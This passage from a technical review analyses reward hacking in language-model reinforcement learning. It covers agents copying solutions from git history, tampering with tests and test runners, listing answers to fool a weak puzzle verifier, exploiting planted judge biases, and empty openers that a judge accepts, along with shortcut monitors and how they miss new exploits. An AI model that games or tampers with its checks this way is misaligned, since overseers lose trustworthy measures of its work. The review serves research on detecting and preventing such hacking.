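The Qwen team attributes the new exploits, which came late, to the model's growing capability. This is plausible because the agent has to reconnect the project, find the right change and copy it, and a weak agent may fail at any of these steps. But an exploit that starts out rare would also appear late even if the agent's skill never changed. The published results can't separate the two explanations. Either way, counting attempts to use the first leak would not have predicted the later exploits, because they used different commands.

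*Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that agents found the reference solution in the git history during training, until the developers disabled git commands and hid the history.

### Which shortcuts earn more reward

*The Verification Horizon*, also by the Qwen team, gives the most detailed counts from a large training setup. After removing later history and disabling the network for tasks that didn't need it, the team reviewed the model Qwen-Turbo's trajectories on its training tasks for seven kinds of suspicious behavior. Of all the trajectories, 59.99% passed their tests.

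| Behavior | Share of trajectories | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving material that contains the solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Overfitting to the visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.25% | 41.47% |

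Only the first two behaviors passed more often than average. The Qwen team concludes that its precautions removed much of the advantage of the known leaks, and that the main remaining danger was agents actively looking for solutions.

The second conclusion seems sound, but the first is less certain because the table pools easy and hard tasks. Suppose agents tamper with the test program mainly on tasks where honest attempts pass 10% of the time. A 41% pass rate would then be below the overall average but about four times the honest rate on those tasks. GRPO compares rollouts for the same prompt, so it would strongly reinforce the tampering. One would need to compare pass rates within each task to find out which behaviors training favors.

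The team also trained Qwen-Turbo with a monitor that checked each trajectory's commands, network use and file edits, and penalized the parts that matched a list of shortcuts. After each training interval, an AI reviewer read a sample of trajectories and added any new recurring shortcuts to the list. The table below shows results averaged over three versions of SWE-bench.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
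|---|---|---|
| Trajectories that triggered the monitor | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without triggering it | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes (sum of the two rows above) | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained without a monitor passed the tests more often on all three benchmarks, so a developer who compared only pass rates would have chosen it, even though it hacked in more than a third of its attempts.

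These figures don't show that the unmonitored model lost the ability to fix bugs, because the clean score counts every flagged success as a failure, even if the agent could have solved the task honestly. On SWE-bench Verified, the unmonitored model passed about 75% of the attempts in which it triggered no alarm, compared with 66% for the monitored model. But it may have hacked mostly on harder tasks, which would inflate its pass rate on the remaining attempts. The same monitor also supplied both the penalty and the measurement, so the figure of 0.56% excludes any shortcut that the monitor doesn't recognize, including any that the policy learned in order to avoid the penalty.

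The training curves from this experiment are among the clearest signs of a sudden failure in a large run. Without the monitor, the test pass rate could keep rising while clean performance fell, and the team describes a "sharp late-stage degradation". Every pass is either clean or flagged, so if the pass rate holds steady while clean passes fall sharply, flagged passes must rise just as sharply. But the curves combine many shortcuts, so the sudden change may come from one that spread quickly or from several that spread at around the same time.

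How much a leaked solution raises the chance of reward should also depend on how hard the task is. In the Qwen-Turbo data, trajectories that retrieved solution material were only about 1.2 times as likely to pass as the rest, because about 59% of the rest passed too. If honest attempts at harder tasks passed 10% of the time and attempts with a leaked solution passed 70% of the time, the ratio would be 7. This would fit the smaller experiments, in which exploits took over sooner when honest solutions earned little reward.

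The way a run chooses its tasks could amplify the effect. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Maco-RL*, trained 27-billion-parameter models on a mixture of coding, terminal and office tasks. For most types of task, they spend 60% of the sampling budget on tasks that the policy has solved at least once, and give each one the weight

$$w = \exp\!\left[-\frac{(\hat p - 0.25)^2}{2 \cdot 0.25^2}\right],$$

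where $\hat p$ is the share of successes among its latest eight rollouts. This favors tasks that the policy solves occasionally. A task with one success in eight gets a weight of 0.88, and a task with eight successes gets 0.011, so the first comes up about 80 times as often. If the only success came from an exploit, the sampler would keep returning the policy to the task where the exploit worked. Once the exploit always succeeded there, the task would nearly drop out of training. Zhang and colleagues don't test whether their sampler has this effect, but it follows from the formula whenever the verifier accepts the exploit.

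### Exploits that a model has read about

A policy can also learn about an exploit before trying it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) told models about exploits, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents in earlier training. They then trained the models in coding environments that the company had used in production. Models that learned to hack these environments also behaved badly in unrelated tests.

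Anthropic has not published the full details of its environments or training methods, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the study with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Their paper is *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used programming contest problems with three deliberate weaknesses and removed the problems that a strong model could solve in one try.

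In one version, the models first trained on about 70,000 made-up news articles, papers and blog posts that described the exploits. This taught the models about the exploits but mostly didn't make them more likely to use them, unless the prompt gave some encouragement. During reinforcement learning, both Olmo models (7 and 32 billion parameters) then learned to hack in both of their runs. Neither of the two GPT-OSS models did, although both learned to hack when the prompt also described the exploits. Measuring how often a model hacks before training may therefore miss knowledge that matters later. Because such measurements use a limited number of samples, they could also miss a small increase in a very low baseline rate.

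In another version, Golechha and colleagues described the exploits in the prompt and told the models not to use them. The researchers tried three strengths of KL penalty, including zero, and all four models still learned to hack under most of them. In one run, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to hack and then stopped, and some models lost the behavior and later relearned it. An exploit rate measured at one point in training, whether high or low, may therefore not last.

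### Logic puzzles with a weak checker

A policy can exploit a verifier without tools or access to files. Earlier reports, including work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in 2025, described agents that interfered with their tests. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied an exploit that consists only of a written answer.

Each puzzle describes a set of trains, some going east and the others west. The model has to find a general rule that explains the directions, for example that a train goes east if it carries a red car. The weak verifier only checks whether the answer gives every train in the puzzle the right direction, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding a rule. A stronger verifier renames the trains and cars and checks the answer again, which rejects a list of names because only a real rule still works after the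 renaming.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with a weak verifier and one with a stronger verifier, and scored both runs with both verifiers. In the run trained with the weak verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250, then diverged sharply as the weak verifier's score kept rising and the stronger one's leveled off. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the run trained with the stronger verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout. The runs differed only in their verifier, so this is strong evidence that the weak verifier caused the hacking.

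The failure was partly sudden and partly gradual. It began suddenly, in that the scores showed little sign of trouble for half the run. But the exploit then spread over some 250 steps, whereas Prime Intellect's hidden word took only about 20 to go from near zero to half of all responses. If every answer earns either 0 or 10 points, the final gap means that about 35% of answers used the shortcut. An engineer who compared the scores every 50 steps would have had several chances to notice. True performance stopped improving but didn't fall, perhaps because the model used the shortcut mostly on puzzles it couldn't solve.

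Tests of finished models support that explanation. Across all the models Helff and colleagues examined, 458 of the 498 shortcuts were on the harder half of the puzzles. They also compared Olmo 3 32B with Olmo 3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning in the same setup. On 1,000 puzzles, Olmo 3 used no shortcuts and Olmo 3.1 used 13. Helff and colleagues conclude that the model discovered the shortcut during the additional training, which then reinforced it. This interpretation is reasonable but rests on one pair of models, and the longer-trained model also did worse on the easiest puzzles (81% correct, compared with 99%). Comparing two snapshots also can't show when the shortcut appeared.

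The usual training curves would not have revealed the problem. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the model family that Helff and colleagues used, shows apparently healthy curves for the 7-billion-parameter model's reinforcement learning, with reward rising steadily and KL divergence growing gradually. Reward also kept climbing in the run with the weak verifier, and only the second verifier showed that the model had stopped learning to find rules.

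### Long runs without a reported collapse

In several of the longest published runs, no exploit was reported to have taken over. *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps, using 16,000 GPU-hours. It used a KL penalty, periodic resets and controls on the variety of responses to keep training stable.

Later work extended this run and found a plateau. *RLVE* (2025) started from a version already trained for over 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems improved its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by only 0.49 percentage points. Training instead on new, automatically generated problems whose difficulty adapted to the model's ability added 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours. *BroRL* (2025) took a model that had stopped improving after 3,000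 steps and got further gains by sampling hundreds of rollouts per problem. These results suggest that the plateau came from a lack of useful training signal. But more rollouts also make the policy more likely to sample a rare exploit, so increasing their number could be risky with a weaker verifier.

The longest runs come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours, and a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, for 7,100 steps. Every 100 steps, they measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted the results with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

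$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $C$ is the compute used so far, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which half of the total gain has arrived, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the earliest part, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. This is a real forecasting success, but an easier one than the doubling suggests. The fitted values were $A = 0.645$, $B = 1.70$ and $C_{\text{mid}} \approx 10{,}900$ GPU-hours. The share of the total gain that the model had achieved by 50,000 GPU-hours was therefore

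$$\frac{1}{1 + (10{,}900/50{,}000)^{1.70}} \approx 93\%,$$

and the same formula gives 98% at 100,000. The second half of the run could add at most about 3 percentage points to the pass rate, so a forecast of no further change would have been nearly as accurate. For comparison, the fitted ceiling varied by up to 1.5 percentage points between repeated smaller runs.

The choice of formula mattered more. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the same first half of the run, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the pass rate leveled off near 65%.

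*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested the sigmoid on other tasks, along with a simpler formula in which the pass rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. The simpler formula approximates the middle of the sigmoid, where most runs with limited budgets end. Both formulas fit the observed data well. Extrapolations to twice the compute were reliable for mathematics but varied more for coding and planning, which the researchers attribute to noisier training.

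Neither formula can describe overoptimization. If $A$ is greater than $R_0$ and $B$ is positive, the sigmoid rises at every level of compute. Gao's formula has a peak because it describes gold reward, which training doesn't directly optimize. The sigmoid describes the pass rate, which is the proxy reward measured on new problems.

### Whether these runs could have shown hacking

A model that had only memorized its training answers would have failed on the 1,000 held-out problems. But Khatri and colleagues used the same kind of automatic checker for validation as for training, so any exploit that works on all problems would have counted as success in both.

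If the policy had learned late in the run to get wrong answers accepted, the pass rate would have risen above the predicted curve. It did not, so such an exploit probably did not become common in the second half. An exploit that spread earlier could have become part of the fitted curve, and one that only replaced correct answers would not have changed the pass rate. Such exploits are less likely in mathematics than in coding, because the policy only writes text and the checker compares the final answer with a known one. The run is good evidence that 7,000 steps of reinforcement learning don't inevitably cause a collapse, but weak evidence about agents that can search a network or edit files.

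Runs scored by verifiers show few signs of gradual decline, but one appeared in runs with smaller batches, where scores on separate benchmarks stopped improving early while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising. This gap opened gradually and needn't involve an exploit, since a policy can become too specialized in the type of problem it trains on. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports a similar pattern for RLVR, with performance on many benchmarks improving early and then leveling off or declining.

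Training can also collapse for reasons unrelated to the reward. The first method that Khatri and colleagues tried became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of responses were cut off at the length limit. A version of GRPO failed after about 6,000 GPU-hours. With another method, performance sometimes dropped suddenly partway through a run. The successful forecasts apply to the methods that remained stable, which the researchers could identify only by running them. Zhang and colleagues saw reward collapse when they alternated between types of task instead of mixing them in every batch.

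Developers can distinguish these collapses from hacking by tracking the proxy reward, which also falls when training becomes unstable. During the hacking in the Qwen-Turbo run and the train puzzles, the proxy reward stayed high or kept rising while true performance fell or stalled. A sudden drop in the training reward is therefore weak evidence of hacking.

Sudden improvement is ambiguous as well. *T1* measured performance every 10 steps on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal. The score stayed between 55.1% and 57.3% from step 20 to step 60, jumped to 61.8% at step 70 and reached 64.0% at step 110. The score at step 70 is about four solved tasks above the top of the earlier range, and repeated tests of the same model can vary by about three. The jump could come from an exploit, ordinary learning or luck, and someone would have to read the trajectories to tell which.

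The newest runs sample so many rollouts per step that they are likely to discover rare exploits in fewer steps. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on a later generation of its models, describes training on about 25,000 rollouts per step, with 16 for each of 1,568 prompts. If a policy used an exploit in one of every 100,000 rollouts, it would first do so after 4 or 5 steps on average. With the 512 rollouts per step that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, it would take nearly 200 steps. Scores on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, rose steadily during the MiMo run, from 58.4 to 72.6 for the larger of two models. Xiaomi also built several layers of defense against reward hacking into the training.

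## Runs scored by judge models and reward models

Judge models with rubrics and learned reward models give partial credit, unlike pass-or-fail tests, so a policy can gain a little reward from a small flaw in the scoring without finding a trick that passes outright. This can lead to gradual decline, but exploits have also suddenly taken over runs scored this way.

### Weak and strong judges

Mahmoud and colleagues give the most detailed account of gradual decline. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical questions and on science questions. Each domain had two runs that differed only in the judge, which was GPT-4o-mini in one and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in the other. Their reference reward uses the same rubrics but credits a criterion only if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all agree that the response meets it.

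Every 25 steps, they graded the policy's responses to 300 test prompts per domain and looked at what it had just gained. Let $N_c = 1$ if the training judge credits criterion $c$ now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and let $J_c = 1$ if all three reference judges reject it. With $w_c$ as the criterion's weight, the exploitation rate is

$$E = \frac{\sum_c w_c N_c J_c}{\sum_c w_c N_c}.$$

This is a share of newly credited rubric weight, whereas the exploit rate is a share of responses.

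With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Training reward rose sharply in both domains, but the reference reward soon leveled off. In medicine, the reference reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. With the strong judge, the two rewards stayed close together, and the exploitation rate showed no upward trend. It was between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

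The exploitation rate can rise even when the policy isn't exploiting the judge any faster. If a checkpoint has 39 false new credits and 61 genuine ones, the rate is 39%. If the genuine ones then drop to 21 because the policy has learned most of what it can, the rate rises to 65% with the same number of false credits. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the number of false credits also grew, but part of the rise in the rate probably comes from slower real progress.

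The remaining 15% to 28% under the strong judge is hard to interpret. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with human experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the three reference judges did. Some of the credits the panel rejected may therefore have been correct.

They also scored the medical runs on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

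| Step | HealthBench score, weak judge | HealthBench score, strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 300 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 400 | 28.0 | 31.3 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200. By step 450 it had lost 19% of its gain, based on the scores Mahmoud and colleagues report, although they put the loss at a quarter. If distance grew in proportion to steps, Gao's formula would predict a loss of more than half the gain by then. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 may have slowed the drift. Each setting had only one training run, so it's unclear how much the peak would move with a different random seed.

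What the policy exploited hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 false credits by cause:

- In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion.
- In 35%, the judge credited something that the response only implied.
- In 29%, the judge accepted something related to the criterion but not specific enough.

These shares stayed nearly constant over time and were similar for both judges, although the weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits. This looks like many small errors accumulating, which fits the gradual model. But the categories are broad, and one of them could contain a particular phrase that spread quickly. In the medical setting with the weak judge, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters followed almost the same path, starting near 39% and rising by about 25 percentage points.

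*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern at different speeds and shows that a gradual decline can still be large. In medicine, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined until the run ended at step 600, while the proxy kept rising to 72%. In science, the gold score fell by 22 points from a peak of 67.5%.

### What a better judge leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested whether a policy trained with the strong judge gave better answers overall. They showed the reference judges pairs of medical answers, each with one answer from the trained policy and one from the original model. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance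 and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The judges without rubrics were not neutral either, because they were instructed to mark down padding and count false claims. But they also rated the trained policy slightly lower overall on HealthBench questions, where answers grew less. The HealthBench score and these judges' ratings are both reasonable gold standards, yet the same run improved on the first and got worse on the second. A curve fitted only to HealthBench scores would have looked like a healthy run approaching its ceiling.

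Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop training that needs no outside judge, the *self-internalization gap*. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten responses, then compare the log probability that the policy gives these responses with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to answer as if it could see the rubric. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the reference reward's peak, whereas training reward peaked at or near the end. Because the gap measures progress toward the rubric, it presumably can't detect a decline in qualities that the rubric omits.

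### A bias planted in the judge

To study one flaw at a time, Wang and colleagues built an environment called CHERRL, in which they add a known bias to an otherwise ordinary score:

$$\text{proxy reward} = \text{clean reward} + 0.5\,b.$$

A judge scores each response against a rubric to give the clean reward. A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if the response has a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. In a small check, the clean reward differed from human scores by only 0.095 on average on a 0-to-1 scale, though it is still an imperfect gold standard.

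They planted four biases in each of two datasets, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench:

- The **lexical** bias favored certain words, such as "empower" in VerInstruct or a closing "feel free" in HealthBench.
- The **tone** bias favored warm closing phrases.
- The **self-praise** bias favored claims that the answer was good.
- The **format** bias favored a particular structure, which in VerInstruct had three parts.

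They then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in each of the eight settings.

Wang and colleagues define onset using two signals. The first is the average gap between proxy and clean reward. Because the bonus is worth 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means 20% of responses earned it. The second is the share of top-scoring responses (those with a proxy reward of at least 0.99) in which a separate pattern match finds the feature. They smooth both signals over five steps and find the first step where both pass their thresholds. They repeat this for 12 combinations of thresholds, take the most common result as the onset and report the full range.

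The signals aren't independent. A mediocre response with a clean reward of 0.5 reaches the top-scoring group if it gets the bonus, while a response without the bonus needs almost full marks, so the feature will look more common among top scores than among all responses. Requiring both signals still guards against mistakes by the judge that awards the bonus.

| Dataset | Bias | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
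|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

In the other two settings, tone in VerInstruct and format in HealthBench, no hacking appeared during the run. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare in their domains for the policy to discover in time, but they didn't test this with longer runs.

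The late exploits did the most damage. Without a planted bias, training raised the model's score on a HealthBench evaluation from 42.8 to 47.4. With the lexical bias, the score rose only to 44.4, and with self-praise it fell to 36.1.

### Discoverability and exploitability

Wang and colleagues separate how soon a policy finds a bias (*discoverability*) from how fast it then exploits it (*exploitability*). They explain discoverability by whether the favored feature tends to appear in good responses anyway. Let $B$ mean that a response has the feature and $T$ that its clean reward is above 0.5. The odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps, is

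$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(B \mid T)\,/\,(1 - P(B \mid T))}{P(B \mid \text{not } T)\,/\,(1 - P(B \mid \text{not } T))}.$$

An odds ratio of 1 means that good and bad responses are equally likely to have the feature. If 10% of bad responses contained self-praise, an odds ratio of 0.53 would mean that about 5.6% of good ones did. Ordinary training would then tend to make self-praise rarer before the policy could learn that it raises the reward.

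Within each dataset, a lower odds ratio goes with a later onset. But there are only six runs, both of the latest onsets come from the same kind of bias, and Wang and colleagues don't report baseline rates, which could also explain the pattern.

Their follow-up weakens the case further. They repeated the VerInstruct format run and the HealthBench lexical run with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and calculated the odds ratio over the first 30 steps as well. Format always had the later onset, so it should have had the lower odds ratio, but its ratio was higher in five of the six comparisons. With a bonus of 0.3, for example, format had an odds ratio of 0.88 and an onset at step 316, while lexical had an odds ratio of 0.79 and an onset at step 133. Wang and colleagues conclude that the relationship holds at every bonus size, but these figures don't support it across datasets. A feature that accompanies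 good answers is plausibly easier to discover, but the odds ratio alone looks like an unreliable way to predict when that will happen.

Exploitability differed less between biases. In most of the hacked runs, the feature spread rapidly after onset. In the HealthBench lexical run, for example, it went from 20% to 60% of responses in 18 steps. The one large exception was the VerInstruct format bias, which took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%.

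Wang and colleagues attribute this to difficulty. When they asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded in 100% of trials for the lexical feature, 98.7% for tone, 95% for self-praise and 66% for format. Difficulty probably contributes, but ability alone doesn't limit a policy to 30% if it can produce the format two times out of three when asked. With only one slow case, it's hard to rule out other causes, such as a conflict between the three-part structure and what the prompts ask for.

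A larger bonus didn't speed up the format bias. The HealthBench lexical bias took 29 steps to rise from 20% to 60% with a bonus of 0.3 and 18 steps with a bonus of 0.5, but doubling the bonus to 1.0 made no further difference. One would expect this because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of rewards within a group. Once the bonus accounts for most of that variation, increasing it changes the advantages very little.

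A gradual onset is also harder to date. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that searched the training logs for the start of hacking without access to the clean reward or the bonus. Its estimates for the six hacked runs were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them in the format run. A simpler monitor that checked sampled responses one step at a time raised no alarm in three of the six runs. Warm closings and similar habits look harmless in a single response, so a monitor may need to compare early responses with late ones to detect them.

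### A habit that spread across model releases

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes ChatGPT's accidental bias toward the word "goblin". Use of the word rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, mostly in harmless metaphors. OpenAI didn't find the level especially alarming at the time, but use rose again with GPT-5.4.

The cause was a reward meant to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI compared responses to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that the reward favored responses with those words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with the personality as without it.

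The habit also spread beyond the prompts where OpenAI applied the reward. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI then used some of the model's responses as examples for later fine-tuning, which made the habit stronger in the next model. Training for GPT-5.5 had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

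Rewards for single words took over within tens of steps in Prime Intellect's experiments and in CHERRL. The increase in goblin mentions took months, probably because the reward for them was slight, applied to only some prompts and competed with many others. But OpenAI compares model releases and doesn't give rates by training step, so the increase within any one run may have been faster than the overall trend suggests. The case does show that a bias can carry over from one run to the next. A developer who measured only the change within the latest run would have missed most of the increase.

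### A judge that accepted empty answers

At the other extreme, a policy can stop attempting the task altogether. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer and returned yes or no. The policy's responses shrank sharply to fewer than 30 tokens. It had learned to write only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting them.

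In later tests, the judge accepted the opener "Thought process:" as a correct answer to 67% of questions in a general reasoning benchmark and 91% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. A policy that could solve only half of the general questions would therefore receive more reward by outputting only the opener than by trying to solve them. The opener also works on almost any prompt.

The judge returned only yes or no, but the flaw was in how a language model read the response, so it is relevant to graded rewards too. The flaw also complicates the advice to use a stronger judge. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders better than the 7-billion-parameter version did on ordinary responses, but it accepted 67% of empty answers, compared with 13% for the smaller model, averaged over ten such answers and five benchmarks. Mahmoud and colleagues chose their strong judge by its accuracy on responses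 from the original policy, which can't show how a judge will treat responses that no normal policy writes.

Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem by fine-tuning a judge on 20,000 extra examples, each containing only the first sentence of a solution and labeled "incorrect". The new judges accepted almost none of the empty answers. Unlike the slow cases, the original collapse was easy to see without a gold reward, because response length plunged while KL divergence surged.

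### DeepSeek's helpfulness reward

The run in *DeepSeek-R1* where CodeForces performance fell as reward rose is harder to classify. The reward model had the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1, with an added output for the score, so a small reward model can't explain the failure. But it judged only the final summary of a response, not the reasoning before it, and its training data contained no reasoning questions.

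DeepSeek calls the result reward hacking and suggests that biases in the reward model led the policy away from what people want. The evidence also fits a simpler explanation, which is that training for helpful summaries eroded a skill the reward didn't measure, even if the summaries improved. The fall in CodeForces performance doesn't show whether the summaries became less helpful. Finding out would require human ratings of them.

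### What separates the gradual cases from the sudden ones

The clearest difference is how much reward a single flaw adds. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues classified had about 26 criteria per prompt, so fooling the judge on an average criterion adds about 0.04 to the reward. The planted bonus in CHERRL adds 0.5, and an accepted opener earns the full reward. Under GRPO, a rollout with one extra false credit will barely stand out from its group, while one with the bonus usually will.

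How widely a flaw applies probably matters too, as it seemed to for coding exploits. A model can end almost any medical answer with "Feel free to ask", but whether it can get credit for meeting only half of a criterion depends on the criterion.

The format bias shows that a large, widely available bonus doesn't guarantee a fast takeover if the policy has trouble earning it. The speed of a takeover is also a poor guide to when it starts. Self-praise had the latest onsets in CHERRL but then spread quickly, while the format bias started more than 150 steps earlier and was still spreading slowly long afterwards.

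One run can fail both gradually and suddenly. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run whose accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9% by step 1,000 while the reward held at about 0.50. At step 1,302, the training score collapsed as responses grew too long. Doubling the length limit didn't prevent another collapse at step 1,416. The report attributes both failures to the shape of the reward. That is a reasonable explanation of the slow decline, but the sudden drop looks more like unstable training than further reward hacking.

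## Why the same run can look smooth or abrupt

The same process can look like a smooth decline in quality or a series of sudden exploits, depending partly on what researchers average over and what they put on the x-axis. Some failures don't fit this explanation.

### Adding exploits together

A made-up example shows the combined effect of many exploits. In one run, gold reward peaks at 1.00. Over the next 1,000 steps, 100 exploits take over, one every 10 steps, and each reduces the remaining gold reward by 1%. In another run, 500 steps after the peak, a single exploit takes over and reduces gold reward by 60%. Every exploit in both runs takes 20 steps to spread.

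| Steps after the peak | Gold reward, 100 exploits | Gold reward, one exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 520 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 750 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

The total losses are similar whether there are 100 exploits or one, and each exploit spreads equally fast. But the largest fall within any 20 steps is about 2% with 100 exploits and 60% with one.

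An evaluation would hardly ever reveal the small drops, because a score of 60% on 300 pass-or-fail questions has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, several times the effect of one exploit. Irregular timing wouldn't make the drops much easier to see. If the 100 exploits began at random points in the 1,000 steps, gold reward at the midpoint would typically be within 3 points of the value in the table.

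The curve is smooth only if the exploits take over at widely spread times. Such a spread is plausible. In the earlier two-option example, if the update divides by the standard deviation and groups are very large, the takeover time differs by a factor of about 30 between baseline rates of 1% and 0.001%. But if all 100 exploits took over in the same 20 steps, perhaps because the policy had become more likely to cheat in general, gold reward would fall by 63% almost at once. So a sudden drop doesn't prove that a single exploit is responsible.

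### Averaging over prompts and seeds

Averaging over prompts can also hide sudden changes. Suppose a policy switches to an exploit within 5 steps on any given prompt, but the switches on different prompts are spread evenly over 250 steps. The average exploit rate then rises in a nearly straight line. This might be how the shortcut in the train puzzles spread over some 250 steps.

An average can change even when the mix of correct and hacked answers stays the same for every prompt. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied this with a tiny language model and 64 multiplication problems. Each problem had only 100 possible answers, few enough to calculate every probability exactly. The verifier accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer.

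In theory, maximizing reward with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ leads to the policy

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

When two answers to a prompt have the same reward, training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the odds between a correct answer and an accepted wrong one never change. Yet in this environment, the hacked share of accepted answers, pooled over all prompts, rises by 5.7 percentage points.

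The share of hacks among all accepted answers can rise even if it stays the same on each prompt. For example, a verifier might accept 80% of answers to an easy prompt, of which 10% are hacks, and 10% of answers to a hard prompt, of which 60% are hacks. With 100 answers to each prompt, 14 of the 90 accepted answers are hacks, or 16%. If training raises acceptance to 100% on both prompts without changing the share of hacks on either, 70 of the 200 accepted answers are hacks, or 35%. The overall share rises because the hard prompt now supplies half of the accepted answers, up from a ninth.

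Actual training departs from this theoretical optimum, partly because prompts share parameters. When only one problem accepted a particular wrong answer, the average hacked share per prompt fell from about 13% to 2.5%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16%. With separate parameters for each prompt, the number of problems that accepted the answer made almost no difference. An exploit that works on every problem may therefore spread across prompts closer to the same time, and look more sudden, than one that works on a few. This is an inference, because the figures compare final levels, not timing.

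Averages over random seeds have the same problem. The 16% figure is the mean of ten runs. Five ended below the starting share, four ended somewhat above it, and one reached 56%. Judging by the mean, hacking barely changed, which is a poor description of most of the runs. The learning rate also had a large effect. When Li and colleagues tripled it, the hacked share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

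Averaging several runs can make sudden exploits look gradual if they start at different times. Suppose the exploit rate in each of ten runs rises from zero to 90% within 20 steps, but the first rise starts at step 50 and another starts every 50 steps until step 500. The average exploit rate then rises by 9 percentage points every 50 steps. At step 275 it is 45%, although five runs are at 90% and the other five are still at zero.

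Onset times vary this much in real runs. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight training recipes with ten seeds. In the seven recipes where onset times varied, the median onset time of five runs differed from that of the other five by 27% on average.

### Steps, KL divergence and log odds

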